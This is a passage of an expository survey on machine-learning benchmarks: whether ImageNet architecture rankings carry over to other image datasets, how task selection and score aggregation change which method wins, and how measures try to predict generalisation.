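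To isolate this factor, Tuggener and colleagues made versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes and trained the same 500 networks on each. The ranking of the networks with 100 classes was very close to their ranking on all of ImageNet. The agreement weakened with fewer classes, and with two there was almost none.

Some of that decline may be noise. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so two classes leave 100. On 100 images, the score of a network with 80% accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points, which is enough to change the ranking of networks that differ by less. But noise pulls a correlation towards zero and can't reverse its sign, so it doesn't explain why the effect of depth reversed. The correlation between total depth and error was −0.21 on the full ImageNet, where deeper networks did slightly better, but rose to 0.25 with ten classes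 and 0.51 with five, and shallower networks did better in both cases.

The small versions of ImageNet also predicted the other datasets better than the full one did. When Tuggener and colleagues compared each dataset with the version closest to it in number of classes, the correlation rose from −0.10 to 0.45 for CIFAR-10, from −0.44 to 0.29 for Powerline and from 0.48 to 0.81 for the coral reefs. The average over all eight datasets rose from 0.19 to 0.51, and noise can't explain a rise either.

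Removing classes also removes images, so the team ran a control that kept all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each, about as many images in total as the ten-class version has. This raised the correlations with CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline a little, but much less than cutting the number of classes did. The number of classes therefore has more effect than the size of the dataset. Class count is the best-tested explanation in the dispute, although a correlation of 0.29 or 0.45 leaves most of the differences between datasets unexplained.

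This matters in practice because, as *Few-Class Arena* (Cao, OGorman and colleagues, 2025) points out, researchers develop architectures on datasets with 80 to 1,000 classes, while real applications often involve only two to ten, and this gap makes performance in those applications hard to predict.

### Checks on the CIFAR-10 result

Most of the CIFAR-10 networks in this study had error rates between 18% and 40%, while standard networks of a similar kind reach 5% to 6%. If poor training caused the high error rates, it might also have distorted the ranking of the architectures.

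Tuggener and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained all 500 networks for 200 epochs instead of 30, and separately they replaced the first layers with ones designed for small images, which shrink the picture less. Each change brought the best error below 10%, but the correlation with ImageNet fell slightly. In a sample of 20 networks, their ranking barely changed after epoch 30.

They also measured how much the random seed matters by training two networks, one slightly better than the other, 250 times each. The two sets of results hardly overlapped. Seeds could still change the ranking of networks closer in performance than these two, but they can't explain a near-zero correlation across a population this varied.

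These checks make the CIFAR-10 result fairly solid for this population of networks and this way of training. But all 500 networks were trained with the same recipe, so the checks don't show whether each would have done better with its own learning rate.

### Nine landmark networks on ImageNot

Salaudeen and Hardt began by asking whether researchers in the 2010s would have arrived at the same architectures if they had competed on another large dataset.

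To find out, they built ImageNot from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion web images with captions. They listed the nouns in the captions that also appear in WordNet, and removed every noun that ImageNet uses, along with rare, unsafe and overly general ones. They used RoBERTa, a language model, to measure how closely each caption matched the dictionary definition of a noun, and kept the 1,000 nouns with the best matches. RoBERTa works only on text, so this selection could not favour pictures that look like ImageNet's. Each class has 1,000 images for training and 100 for testing.

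Nobody checked the dataset's labels, so many are wrong. Its classes are also unrelated to one another, unlike ImageNet's, which include 147 categories of dogs. A network trained to distinguish its images from ImageNet's was right 97% of the time, whereas networks could hardly distinguish the old CIFAR-10 test images from the new ones.

The nine architectures range from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, to recent designs such as EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt. One is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other instead of sliding filters over the image. Salaudeen and Hardt already knew the ImageNet ranking and could have kept tuning a network until it reached its expected rank, so they fixed the tuning rules beforehand. Every network started with its published ImageNet settings and got the same number of tuning runs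 over the same few hyperparameters. They would widen the search only if a network failed to train, and then they would widen it for all nine.

The nine networks ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Nine networks can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Accuracy ran from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the gains relative to AlexNet were nearly the same. When each network's accuracy was divided by AlexNet's, the results for the two datasets fell on a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

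They also trained the nine networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, three times each. Here the order matched only to within the error bars. Accuracy ranged from 89% to 95%, and the error bars of most of the best networks overlapped. We can therefore tell from CIFAR-10 that ConvNeXt is better than AlexNet, but not how the best networks rank.

The evidence for stable rankings among landmark networks is strong, but it has two limitations. ImageNot has 1,000 classes and about a million training images, like ImageNet, so the comparison does not test the effect of the number of classes, which Tuggener and colleagues found to matter. The networks also differ in how they were trained. AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet trained for 90 epochs, the vision transformer for 300, and ConvNeXt and EfficientNet for 600. The last three also trained on blended images, which usually improves accuracy, and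 they are the top three on both datasets. The stable rankings may therefore partly reflect newer training methods rather than architecture.

### Pretrained networks

Most people who need an image classifier adapt a network already trained on ImageNet (a pretrained network) rather than train one from scratch. One way is to keep its parameters fixed, treat the outputs of its second-to-last layer as a description of the image, and fit a simple classifier to those descriptions. Another, called fine-tuning, is to continue training the whole network on the new data.

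Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared both with training from scratch. They used 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, and 12 datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and collections of food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. A gain of one point means more at 98% than at 50%, because at 98% it halves the errors. They therefore converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)) and averaged the result over the 12 datasets. The ordinary correlations with ImageNet accuracy, converted in the same way, were:

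| Setting | Correlation with ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Fixed features, all networks trained alike on ImageNet | 0.99 |
| Fixed features, networks downloaded from public collections | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| From scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
| From scratch, the 7 datasets with under 10,000 training images | 0.29 |
| From scratch, the 5 larger datasets | 0.86 |

Ranks were preserved almost perfectly only in the first and third rows, although *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) summarises the whole study that way. The second row shows how much small details of training can matter. The developers of some public networks had used techniques such as label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct answer slightly less than full probability. Kornblith and colleagues tested four such choices on the Inception networks. Together, they changed performance on the other datasets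 by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. An ImageNet leaderboard would not have revealed this, because the four choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

The figures in the table also describe an average over datasets, and results for individual datasets vary a good deal. The published fine-tuning scores give a correlation of 0.94 for CIFAR-10, but only about 0.5 for cars and for aircraft. The ImageNet ranking is therefore a less reliable guide for classifying aircraft than the figure of 0.96 suggests.

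The last two rows suggest that, without pretraining, the ImageNet ranking holds better on large datasets. Kornblith and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ImageNet accuracy may reflect both a network's capacity to learn from many images and the assumptions built into its design, and that on a small dataset the assumptions may matter more than the capacity. ImageNot, with its million images, fits this pattern, but some of the 500-network results don't. The skin lesion dataset has only 10,000 images and a correlation of 0.52, while CIFAR-10 has six times as many images and a correlation of −0.10.

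### Six practical datasets

All 12 of these datasets came from the web, mostly through image searches. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested pretrained networks on six datasets collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4%, and searched over optimisers, learning rates and other settings for each one.

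Across all 19 networks, those that did better on ImageNet generally did better elsewhere too. Among the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet, this relationship mostly disappeared. The last column below comes from a later check that added two stronger networks.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Correlation, 14 networks above 70% | Correlation, with two stronger networks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | identify wild animals | 15 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
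| APTOS | grade eye disease | 5 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Human Protein Atlas | locate proteins in cells | 28 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| SIIM-ISIC | detect melanoma | 2 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Cassava | identify leaf disease | 5 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| EuroSAT | classify land use from satellites | 10 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Some of the progress made since VGG, an architecture from 2014, helped little in classifying cassava leaves. The 13-layer VGG scores 71.6% on ImageNet, almost 12 points below EfficientNet B4, but it had the highest accuracy of all 19 networks on the cassava images.

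A flat relationship could simply mean that the new task is too easy. This is probably the case for EuroSAT, where most networks exceeded 99%. The eye disease task, however, had room for improvement. Fang and colleagues raised the score of a ResNet-50 by about 0.03, on a scale with a maximum of 1, just by altering the colours and geometry of the training images more strongly, whereas switching to newer architectures did not improve results.

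Fang and colleagues considered several possible reasons why their results differ from those of Kornblith and colleagues. The two studies' training sets are similar in size. The practical datasets have fewer classes, but when the team tested CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with their own procedure, they found the same strong correlation as the earlier study. Having few classes is therefore not enough to remove the correlation when the networks are pretrained. The number of parameters in a network also did not predict how well it did on the practical datasets.

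Their explanation is that ImageNet progress carries over to other images from the web but often not to images from elsewhere. In support, they show that most of the practical datasets are further from ImageNet than most of the earlier 12, by a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. This is still a conjecture, since the two groups of datasets differ in many ways besides their source. The results on ImageNot, which consists of web images, are consistent with it. Those of the 500-network study are not, because performance on ImageNet was closely correlated with performance on the museum beetles but not with performance on CIFAR-10, a web dataset. But those networks had no pretraining, so they don't test the conjecture directly.

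More recent models show a similar pattern. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) used 46 pretrained models as fixed feature extractors on nine ecology tasks, from plankton under a microscope to zebras filmed by drones. The rank correlation with ImageNet was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among models scoring above 75% there. Stevens estimates from these figures that the model with the higher ImageNet score does worse on the ecology tasks in about 22% of pairs overall and 30% of pairs in the stronger group. The estimate takes half of one minus the correlation, which is exact for Kendall's tau but not for the Spearman's rho used here. If the scores are roughly normal, the true figures are closer to 31% and 36%. The models also differed in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of organisms, scores almost seven points lower on ImageNet than the general-purpose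 DINOv2, but the two had the same average on the ecology tasks.

### Restriction of range

Fang and colleagues found weaker correlations among the best models, as did Stevens. Some of this weakening would occur even if the relationship between the datasets were the same at every level of performance, because of restriction of range.

Suppose eight networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 on one dataset and 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7 on another, so that each has only swapped places with a neighbour. Spearman's rho is 0.90 for all eight networks, 0.60 for the best four and −1 for the best two, because small disagreements lower the correlation more when the networks being compared are close together.

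We can express this with a simple model. Let each network's score on a dataset be its general quality, with variance σ² across networks, plus a part specific to that dataset, with variance τ². If the specific parts are independent, the correlation between two datasets is

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose τ is 2 points. For networks whose general quality has a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation is 64/68, or 0.94. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the correlation is 1/5, or 0.20. The same pair of datasets can therefore show a high correlation across a decade of progress and a low one among this year's networks. Someone choosing a network today usually faces the low correlation.

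The camera trap results let us check how much of a real decline this explains. Across all 19 networks, the published scores give a correlation of 0.79. Suppose the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. When a selection of networks reduces the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy to a fraction u of its original value, a correlation r should then become

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For the 14 networks above 70%, u is 0.48, so restriction of range alone should lower the correlation from 0.79 to about 0.52. It fell to 0.17. Restriction of range therefore explains more than a third of the decline, and the rest could be a real flattening of the relationship or chance. With only 14 networks, the 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.40 to 0.64, which includes 0.52.

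The slope of the line is more informative, because selecting networks by ImageNet accuracy does not by itself flatten it. Across all 19 networks, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with 0.39 points on the camera traps. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, it came with only 0.11, but this slope has a standard error of about 0.18 and rose to 0.28 after the team added the two stronger networks. The evidence that ImageNet progress has stopped helping is therefore weak for camera traps. It is stronger for eye disease and cassava leaves, where the slopes stayed below 0.1 even with the added networks.

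Restriction of range can't fully explain the lower correlations among the 14 networks above. Those networks span 12 points on ImageNet, while the 16 networks of Kornblith and colleagues span only 9 and had much higher correlations. Averaging over 12 datasets accounts for some of the difference, but the correlation for CIFAR-10 alone was 0.94.

A narrow range of quality does not explain the result of the 500-network study, even though those networks all need the same amount of compute to run, while the nine landmarks span ten years. The 500 networks' errors on CIFAR-10 covered more than 20 points, compared with 6 for the nine landmarks. The same networks kept nearly the same order on ImageNet and Insects, so there were real differences in quality to detect. And a narrow range by itself pushes a correlation towards zero, not to −0.44.

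The argument is stronger if it accounts for how the networks in each group differ. The landmark networks introduced new kinds of layers and came with better training methods, and many of those improvements help on almost any dataset. The 500 random networks all have the same kind of block and nearly the same computing cost, so a deeper network has to use less computation elsewhere, often by being narrower. If depth helps on one dataset but not on another, the dataset-specific parts of the two scores will have a negative covariance c, and the correlation becomes (σ² + c) / (σ² + τ²). With τ = 2 and c = −2, it is 0.91 when σ is 8 but −0.20 when σ is 1. This explanation fits the opposite effects of depth on ImageNet and Powerline and would reconcile the two studies, but it is a conjecture because nobody has trained both groups of networks on the same datasets with the same recipe.

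### Training and image size

Another possibility is that the deeper random networks were badly trained. On Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100, they had higher errors even on their training images. Tuggener and colleagues correctly take this to rule out overfitting, but a network that fits its training images poorly may just need more time or a different learning rate.

They trained the five best and five worst networks on Powerline and Natural for five times as long. The order stayed mostly the same, although the worst networks on Natural clearly improved. This is a weak test because it covers only ten networks from the two extremes and would miss even large changes in the middle of the ranking.

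Pretraining made a bigger difference. When the team trained all 500 networks on ImageNet first, the errors on Powerline and Natural fell drastically and the correlations with ImageNet rose a great deal. On the two CIFAR datasets, where pretraining helped less, the correlations changed little. Tuggener and colleagues think that pretraining masks real differences between architectures. Their data are also consistent with pretraining having helped deep networks that were still undertrained after 20 epochs on a few thousand images.

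CIFAR-10 allows the closest comparison between studies. For networks trained from scratch, the scores published by Kornblith and colleagues on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.68, compared with −0.10 for the 500 random networks. Pretraining and the number of classes can't explain that difference, because neither group was pretrained and the dataset is the same. But the networks differ, and Kornblith and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) for each network and enlarged the CIFAR images to the size their networks had used on ImageNet.

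All three datasets with negative correlations have smaller images than ImageNet, but image size has received little attention in this debate. In the random networks, the last three stages each halve the width and height of their input. A CIFAR image is therefore at most four pixels wide by the final stage, so extra layers there can contribute little. Image size is probably not the only cause, because CIFAR-100 has equally small images and a positive correlation, and first layers designed for small images did not restore the CIFAR-10 ranking. To separate these explanations, researchers could train the 500 designs on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, tuning the learning rate for each design, and train the nine landmark networks on only ten of ImageNot's classes.

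## How the choice of tasks decides which method wins

The ranking of methods can change from one image dataset to another, so many researchers test on a suite of datasets or tasks and combine the results into one score. They still have to choose what goes into the suite and how to combine the results, and either choice can change which method wins.

### Three methods on four datasets

Suppose three methods have the following accuracies, in per cent (the numbers are invented):

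| Method | Digits | Photographs | Satellite images | Skin lesions | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 79 | 71 | 70 | 79.25 | 75.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 98 | 80 | 76 | 50 | 76.00 | 78.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 99 | 81 | 72 | 53 | 76.25 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

A method's average rank is the average of its ranks on the four datasets, where 1 is the best. A has the highest mean, B the highest median and C the best average rank.

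A has the highest mean, despite coming last on three of the four datasets, because its lead on skin lesions is so large. The median of four scores is the average of the middle two, so it leaves out each method's best and worst results. The average rank doesn't reflect the size of the gaps, so C's one-point lead on digits counts as much as A's 17-point lead on skin lesions.

The winner also depends on the datasets, even if everyone uses the mean. C wins on digits and photographs alone. B wins when satellite images are added, with 84.7 to C's 84.0, and A wins when skin lesions are added as well. Three teams could each publish one of these results and be right about the datasets they used.

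### Elections with tasks as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a suite as an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. This lets them apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting from around 1950. Suppose a suite has at least three tasks and three models, uses only the rankings on each task, and has to work for any rankings that might occur. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

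- No single task always decides the result.
- A model that beats another on every task finishes above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

The average rank violates the last condition. Suppose we add three methods to the table that score 73, 74 and 75 on satellite images and come below A, B and C on every other task. C drops from second to fifth on satellite images, and its average rank worsens from 1.5 to 2.25. B stays at 2.0 and now wins, though no score of A, B or C has changed. Zhang and Hardt found this effect in HELM, a suite that ranks language models by how often they beat one another. Adding weaker models changed the order of the top 20%.

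Averaging the scores avoids this problem but relies on a point being worth the same on every task. If we replaced three-quarters of the skin lesion labels with random ones, the expected order of the methods on that dataset would stay the same, but A's lead over B there would shrink from 20 points to 5, and B would have the highest mean. Zhang and Hardt examined seven suites that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They found that the more the models' rankings differ between tasks, the more such irrelevant changes can alter the overall order. They searched for the most disruptive changes, so their figures show how much the order could change, not how much it usually does.

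*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews several of the many other rules. One is the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual task rankings, added up over all tasks. In our table it puts C first, because C beats each rival on three of the four datasets, and adding the three extra methods would not change that. But if A beats B on most tasks, B beats C on most, and C beats A on most, there is no such winner, and an extra method can again affect the order of the others.

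### The benchmark lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of tasks affects the ranking of methods in benchmark suites that researchers use. It ranked methods from published scores on different subsets of tasks and compared these rankings with the ranking on the full suite.

SuperGLUE consists of eight English language understanding tasks. For each possible subset of the tasks, the team averaged each model's scores, using 55 models in total. Most were variants of the Transformer, an architecture that relates each part of its input to every other part. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top three.

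The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) has 19 image tasks in three categories. Seven use ordinary photographs, four use satellite or medical images, and eight require a model to work out the structure of a scene, for instance by counting objects. Of 32 models, a different one did best in each category. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from logged data without trying out actions itself. RL Unplugged compared seven methods for this on 46 Atari games and nine simulated control tasks.

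The table gives the average Kendall's tau between the ranking on a single task and the ranking on the whole suite. It also gives the share of pairs of methods that the two rankings put in opposite order, calculated from tau assuming no ties.

| Suite | Tasks | Models or methods | Average tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 55 | 0.65 | 18% |
| VTAB | 19 | 32 | 0.60 | 20% |
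| RL Unplugged, Atari | 46 | 7 | 0.49 | 26% |
| RL Unplugged, control | 9 | 7 | 0.54 | 23% |

A typical single task therefore agrees with the full suite on about three-quarters to four-fifths of pairs of methods. Some VTAB tasks correlate negatively with the full score. One is judging distances in computer-generated scenes. The suite also uses these scenes for a counting task, so they count twice in the average.

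Long Range Arena tests Transformers designed to handle long inputs efficiently. BigBird has the highest average score over the five tasks but does not come first on any of them. Removing the path-finding task from the average puts the ordinary Transformer first, while removing ListOps, a task about nested lists of operations, puts the Sparse Transformer first. Averaging favours BigBird because it does not do very badly on any task, but it may be a poor choice for someone who needs a model for only one of the five.

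Luck alone could produce many different winners. If ten models were equally good and luck decided which one won each of eight tasks, we would expect 5.7 different winners on average. SuperGLUE's eight single tasks have six. VTAB's 19 tasks have 12 winners, while 32 equally good models would produce about 14.5. The correlations show that the models are not all equally good, but those near the top may be. Dehghani and colleagues do not separate luck from real differences between tasks, so their counts show that the winner changes from task to task but not why.

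They also compared ten architectures on the full SuperGLUE suite and on ten smaller selections of its tasks. Four architectures each ranked first at least once, but three others never reached the top five. The Switch Transformer was first or second in ten of the eleven rankings. A suite can therefore be useful for eliminating weak methods even when it can't reliably identify the best one.

### Who chooses the tasks

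Authors rarely choose their benchmarks freely. Dehghani and colleagues describe how reviewers ask why a paper lacks results on a well-known dataset, so authors learn to include it whether or not it suits the question. The team checked papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and every one used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Most GLUE tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, which suits Transformers because they can relate the words of one text directly to those of the other. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged work on different architectures, which is plausible but can't be tested directly.

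Whether a method wins on a benchmark also depends on when it appears. Over the years, researchers collect tricks for a benchmark, such as training on one GLUE task before fine-tuning on another. A new method that can't use these tricks is at a disadvantage, even if it would have won when the benchmark was new.

In fields without a standard benchmark, authors have too much freedom in how they test their methods. Researchers who study recommender systems have not agreed on how to split the popular datasets into training and test data, or on how to measure success. In one case that Dehghani and colleagues cite, two measures ranked the same methods in opposite order. Papers on Atari games have used 49 or 57 games and different rules for when a game ends. Authors can unintentionally choose a setup that favours their method by leaving out the experiments that failed.

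Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much an author could gain by choosing the datasets. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets and, for each method, looked for the subset of datasets on which it ranked best. With four datasets, a typical number in that field, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could reach the top three. With three datasets, the figures were about 54% and 92%. Even with six, 77% could reach the top three.

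Some methods benefit much more than others from selective choice of datasets. Informer, a Transformer for long series, ranked anywhere from first to last on single datasets, but a suitable choice of up to five datasets makes it the winner. ETS, a classical method based on level, trend and seasonality, ranked consistently well on all but one dataset. These percentages are upper limits on what deliberate selection can achieve and don't measure how often authors select datasets this way.

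*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) tests a deliberately silly change to a standard way of comparing time series, which is to delete the first quarter of each series. The changed method beat the original on all twenty datasets in the comparison, but only because the researchers had picked those twenty after seeing the results. On the whole archive, the advantage disappeared. As the paper points out, a reader shown only the twenty results could not tell whether the datasets were chosen before or after the experiments.

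A developer can also leave the suite unchanged and train directly on its datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models this as buying votes, with a fixed price for each dataset, to find the fewest datasets a developer would need to target. In our invented table, the developer of A would need first place on two more datasets, such as digits and photographs, to win on average rank.

### Small gains on ImageNet

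The same question arises when researchers report small improvements on a single dataset. In self-supervised learning, a network first trains on images without labels, for example by learning to describe two altered copies of a picture in the same way. Researchers then usually fit a simple classifier to those descriptions using ImageNet labels. New methods have often beaten the previous best on ImageNet by only about one point.

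Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested whether such gains carry over to similar datasets. They took twelve methods, all with the same ResNet-50 architecture, and tested them on the ImageNet validation images and five variants. One variant has the same images with corrected labels, and another is ImageNetV2. The other three are Rendition, with images in a variety of styles, Sketch, with black-and-white drawings, and Adversarial, with natural photographs chosen because networks usually get them wrong. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of five of the twelve methods:

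| Method | Validation | ImageNetV2 | Rendition | Sketch | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 2.3 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 2.4 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 1.6 |
| OBoW | 72.8 | 59.8 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 3.3 |

DINO leads MoCo by 0.7 points on the validation images and by 0.3 on ImageNetV2, but trails it by 6.9 on Sketch. Across all twelve methods, validation accuracy correlates at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2 and on the relabelled images, and at about 0.6 with accuracy on each of the other three test sets. The relabelled set's high correlation is partly due to its using the same photographs as the validation set. With only twelve methods, a correlation of 0.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87.

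The small gains mostly hold on new photographs of the same kind, as in the replications by Recht and colleagues, but they predict performance on drawings poorly. MoCo's results on Sketch give little reason to prefer it for classifying photographs.

Ozbulak and colleagues also combined the accuracies on the five variants into one score, and the winner again depended on the rule. MoCo wins if each dataset is weighted by its number of images. OBoW wins on the geometric mean, which multiplies the five accuracies and takes the fifth root, so that only ratios matter. OBoW's 3.3% on Adversarial is 1.8 times MoCo's 1.8%, which raises its geometric mean as much as multiplying its accuracy on any other dataset by 1.8 would. No method could improve on MoCo by that factor on the relabelled images, where MoCo already scores 81%. The geometric mean therefore gives the most influence to Adversarial, where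 every method misclassifies at least 96% of the images.

### Checks on a winning average

Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined how much a higher average usually tells us about the best models on a leaderboard. He took ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables and time series, and compared the top models on each in pairs (20 models on most leaderboards and 14 on two). For each pair, he checked the model with the better average in three ways:

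- **Effect size.** Divide the average lead by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks. The check fails if the result is 0.2 or less, meaning that the lead is at most a fifth of its variation between tasks.
- **Consistency.** Count the share of tasks on which the model wins. The check fails at 60% or less.
- **Stability.** Find the smallest share of tasks whose removal would cost the model its lead. The check fails at 20% or less.

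In our invented table, A leads C by an average of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The effect size is 0.32, which is large enough to pass. A fails on consistency because it wins on only 25% of the datasets. Removing the skin lesion dataset would put C ahead, but A still passes the stability check because one dataset in four is 25%, more than the check allows to be removed. The check can never fail with fewer than five datasets, so it can't detect a fragile result in a paper that uses two or three.

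At least one check failed in 39% of pairs on the most stable leaderboard, MMLU, a language test with 57 subjects, and in 75% on the least stable, which covers time series forecasting. Across all 1,702 pairs, the rate was 52%, so Oh is right that more than half of the comparisons failed, though the rate was below half on four of the ten leaderboards. The rate also depends on the error measure. For the same forecasting models and data, it was 62% with absolute errors and 75% with squared errors, which give more weight to datasets with large errors.

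Failures were most common among the best models. On MMLU, the failure rate was 53% for pairs from the top 10 models and 20% for pairs from the top 60. We should expect this when models have similar scores, and it matters because authors usually claim to have beaten the best existing model.

Oh also argues that adding more tasks does not solve the problem, because the failure rate on MMLU was 30% with 7 subjects and 39% with all 57. This argument is only partly right. Effect size and consistency describe how much a lead varies from task to task. More tasks let us measure this variation more precisely but don't reduce it. They do reduce the uncertainty in the average lead, as long as the tasks are not near-copies of one another. With enough varied tasks, we can be confident that a model is better on average even if it loses on many of them.

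Oh proposes changing how papers word their claims. At six major conferences from 2021 to 2025, between about 20% and 53% of accepted papers used "state of the art" or a variant in their abstracts. The count only matches words, so some of those papers may have been describing earlier work. Oh argues that readers take the phrase to mean a large, consistent and stable advantage, but that papers usually show only a higher average. When the gains are narrow or inconsistent, he recommends writing "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error", and reporting the share of tasks won and the effect size.

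Authors already have the numbers they need for this, so it would take almost no extra work. A paper could report that method A has the highest mean accuracy on four datasets because of a large lead on skin lesions, and that it comes last on the other three. Oh concedes that "ranks first" could come to suggest the same broad superiority, so he wants the extra figures beside it. He also thinks conferences would have to require the change, because an author who makes modest claims alone is at a disadvantage against those who don't. He objects to broad claims based on small evaluations, not to the evaluations themselves.

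### When an average is the right answer

Disagreement between tasks is not necessarily a flaw in a suite, since one task would be enough if they all gave the same ranking. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019), which introduced VTAB, defines a method's score as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks and estimates it by averaging over 19 tasks. A method can have the highest expected performance and still lose on many tasks. Zhai and colleagues also tried more complex ways of combining the scores and found that the relative performance of the methods did not change. On VTAB, the choice of tasks therefore seems to matter much more than the rule for combining scores.

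This is a good defence of averages for anyone who knows which tasks they will face. Suppose a company classifies all four kinds of images in our table, wants as many correct answers as possible, and receives equal numbers of digits, photographs and satellite images. A is the best choice if skin lesions make up more than about 10% of the images; otherwise B is. The company needs an average weighted by its own workload, and it doesn't matter that A comes last on three datasets.

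The defence is weaker for a suite meant to represent a whole field. Zhai and colleagues informally define their distribution as "Tasks that a human can solve, from visual input alone", but they picked their 19 tasks by hand instead of sampling from it. Each task has equal weight, so tasks about the structure of a scene make up 42% of the score and tasks with satellite or medical images 21%, a mix that few users will have in their own work.

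*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no fixed collection of tasks can measure general ability. It compares such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues say that adding tasks to a benchmark would not help, just as adding rooms would not complete the museum. The tasks in GLUE were hardly more systematic than the museum's rooms. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and narrowed them down largely by practical criteria such as licensing, file format and whether existing models still had room to improve.

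They also argue that a point of accuracy matters more in some applications than in others, citing an example from Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for identifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom might want at least 99%. The company in our example could handle this by giving serious mistakes more weight, but the designers of a general suite don't know how serious each mistake will be.

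The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, where an average is easiest to interpret. They argue convincingly that a high score does not prove "general" vision or language understanding, but they do not show that results on a varied suite are useless for predicting results on other tasks. A method that beats its rival on 15 of 19 varied tasks is more likely to win on a twentieth than one that wins on only 4, though how much more likely depends on how closely the new task resembles the ones in the suite.

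## Predicting how well a network will generalise

A benchmark suite can show which network does best, but not why. To find out why, some researchers compute a quantity from a trained network's weights and training data, without using any test images, and check whether it predicts the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. A network that correctly classifies all of the training images and 85% of the test images has a gap of 15 percentage points.

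*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) lists several uses for a measure that predicts how well a network will generalise. People could use it to choose between networks when they have too little data for a test set, or build it into training to get better networks. They could also use it to explain why large networks work at all, but this use needs the broadest evidence.

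### Networks that fit random labels

An older explanation was that a model generalises when it is too simple to memorise its training data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by replacing every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. The images then contain no information about their labels, so a network can fit the labels only by memorising them.

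These are some of their results, in per cent, for networks trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images:

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |

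On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels, without any retuning of its hyperparameters.

The two small Inception networks have the same architecture, hyperparameters and training images, but one has a generalisation gap of about 14 points and the other about 90. Measures that depend only on the architecture can't explain this difference because they are the same for both networks. These measures include the number of parameters and the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way.

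Rademacher complexity has a similar problem. It measures how well a class of models H can match random labels σ₁, ..., σₙ, each +1 or −1, on n training examples:

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If the class can fit any labels, R is close to its maximum of 1, so the theory puts only a trivial upper limit on the gap.

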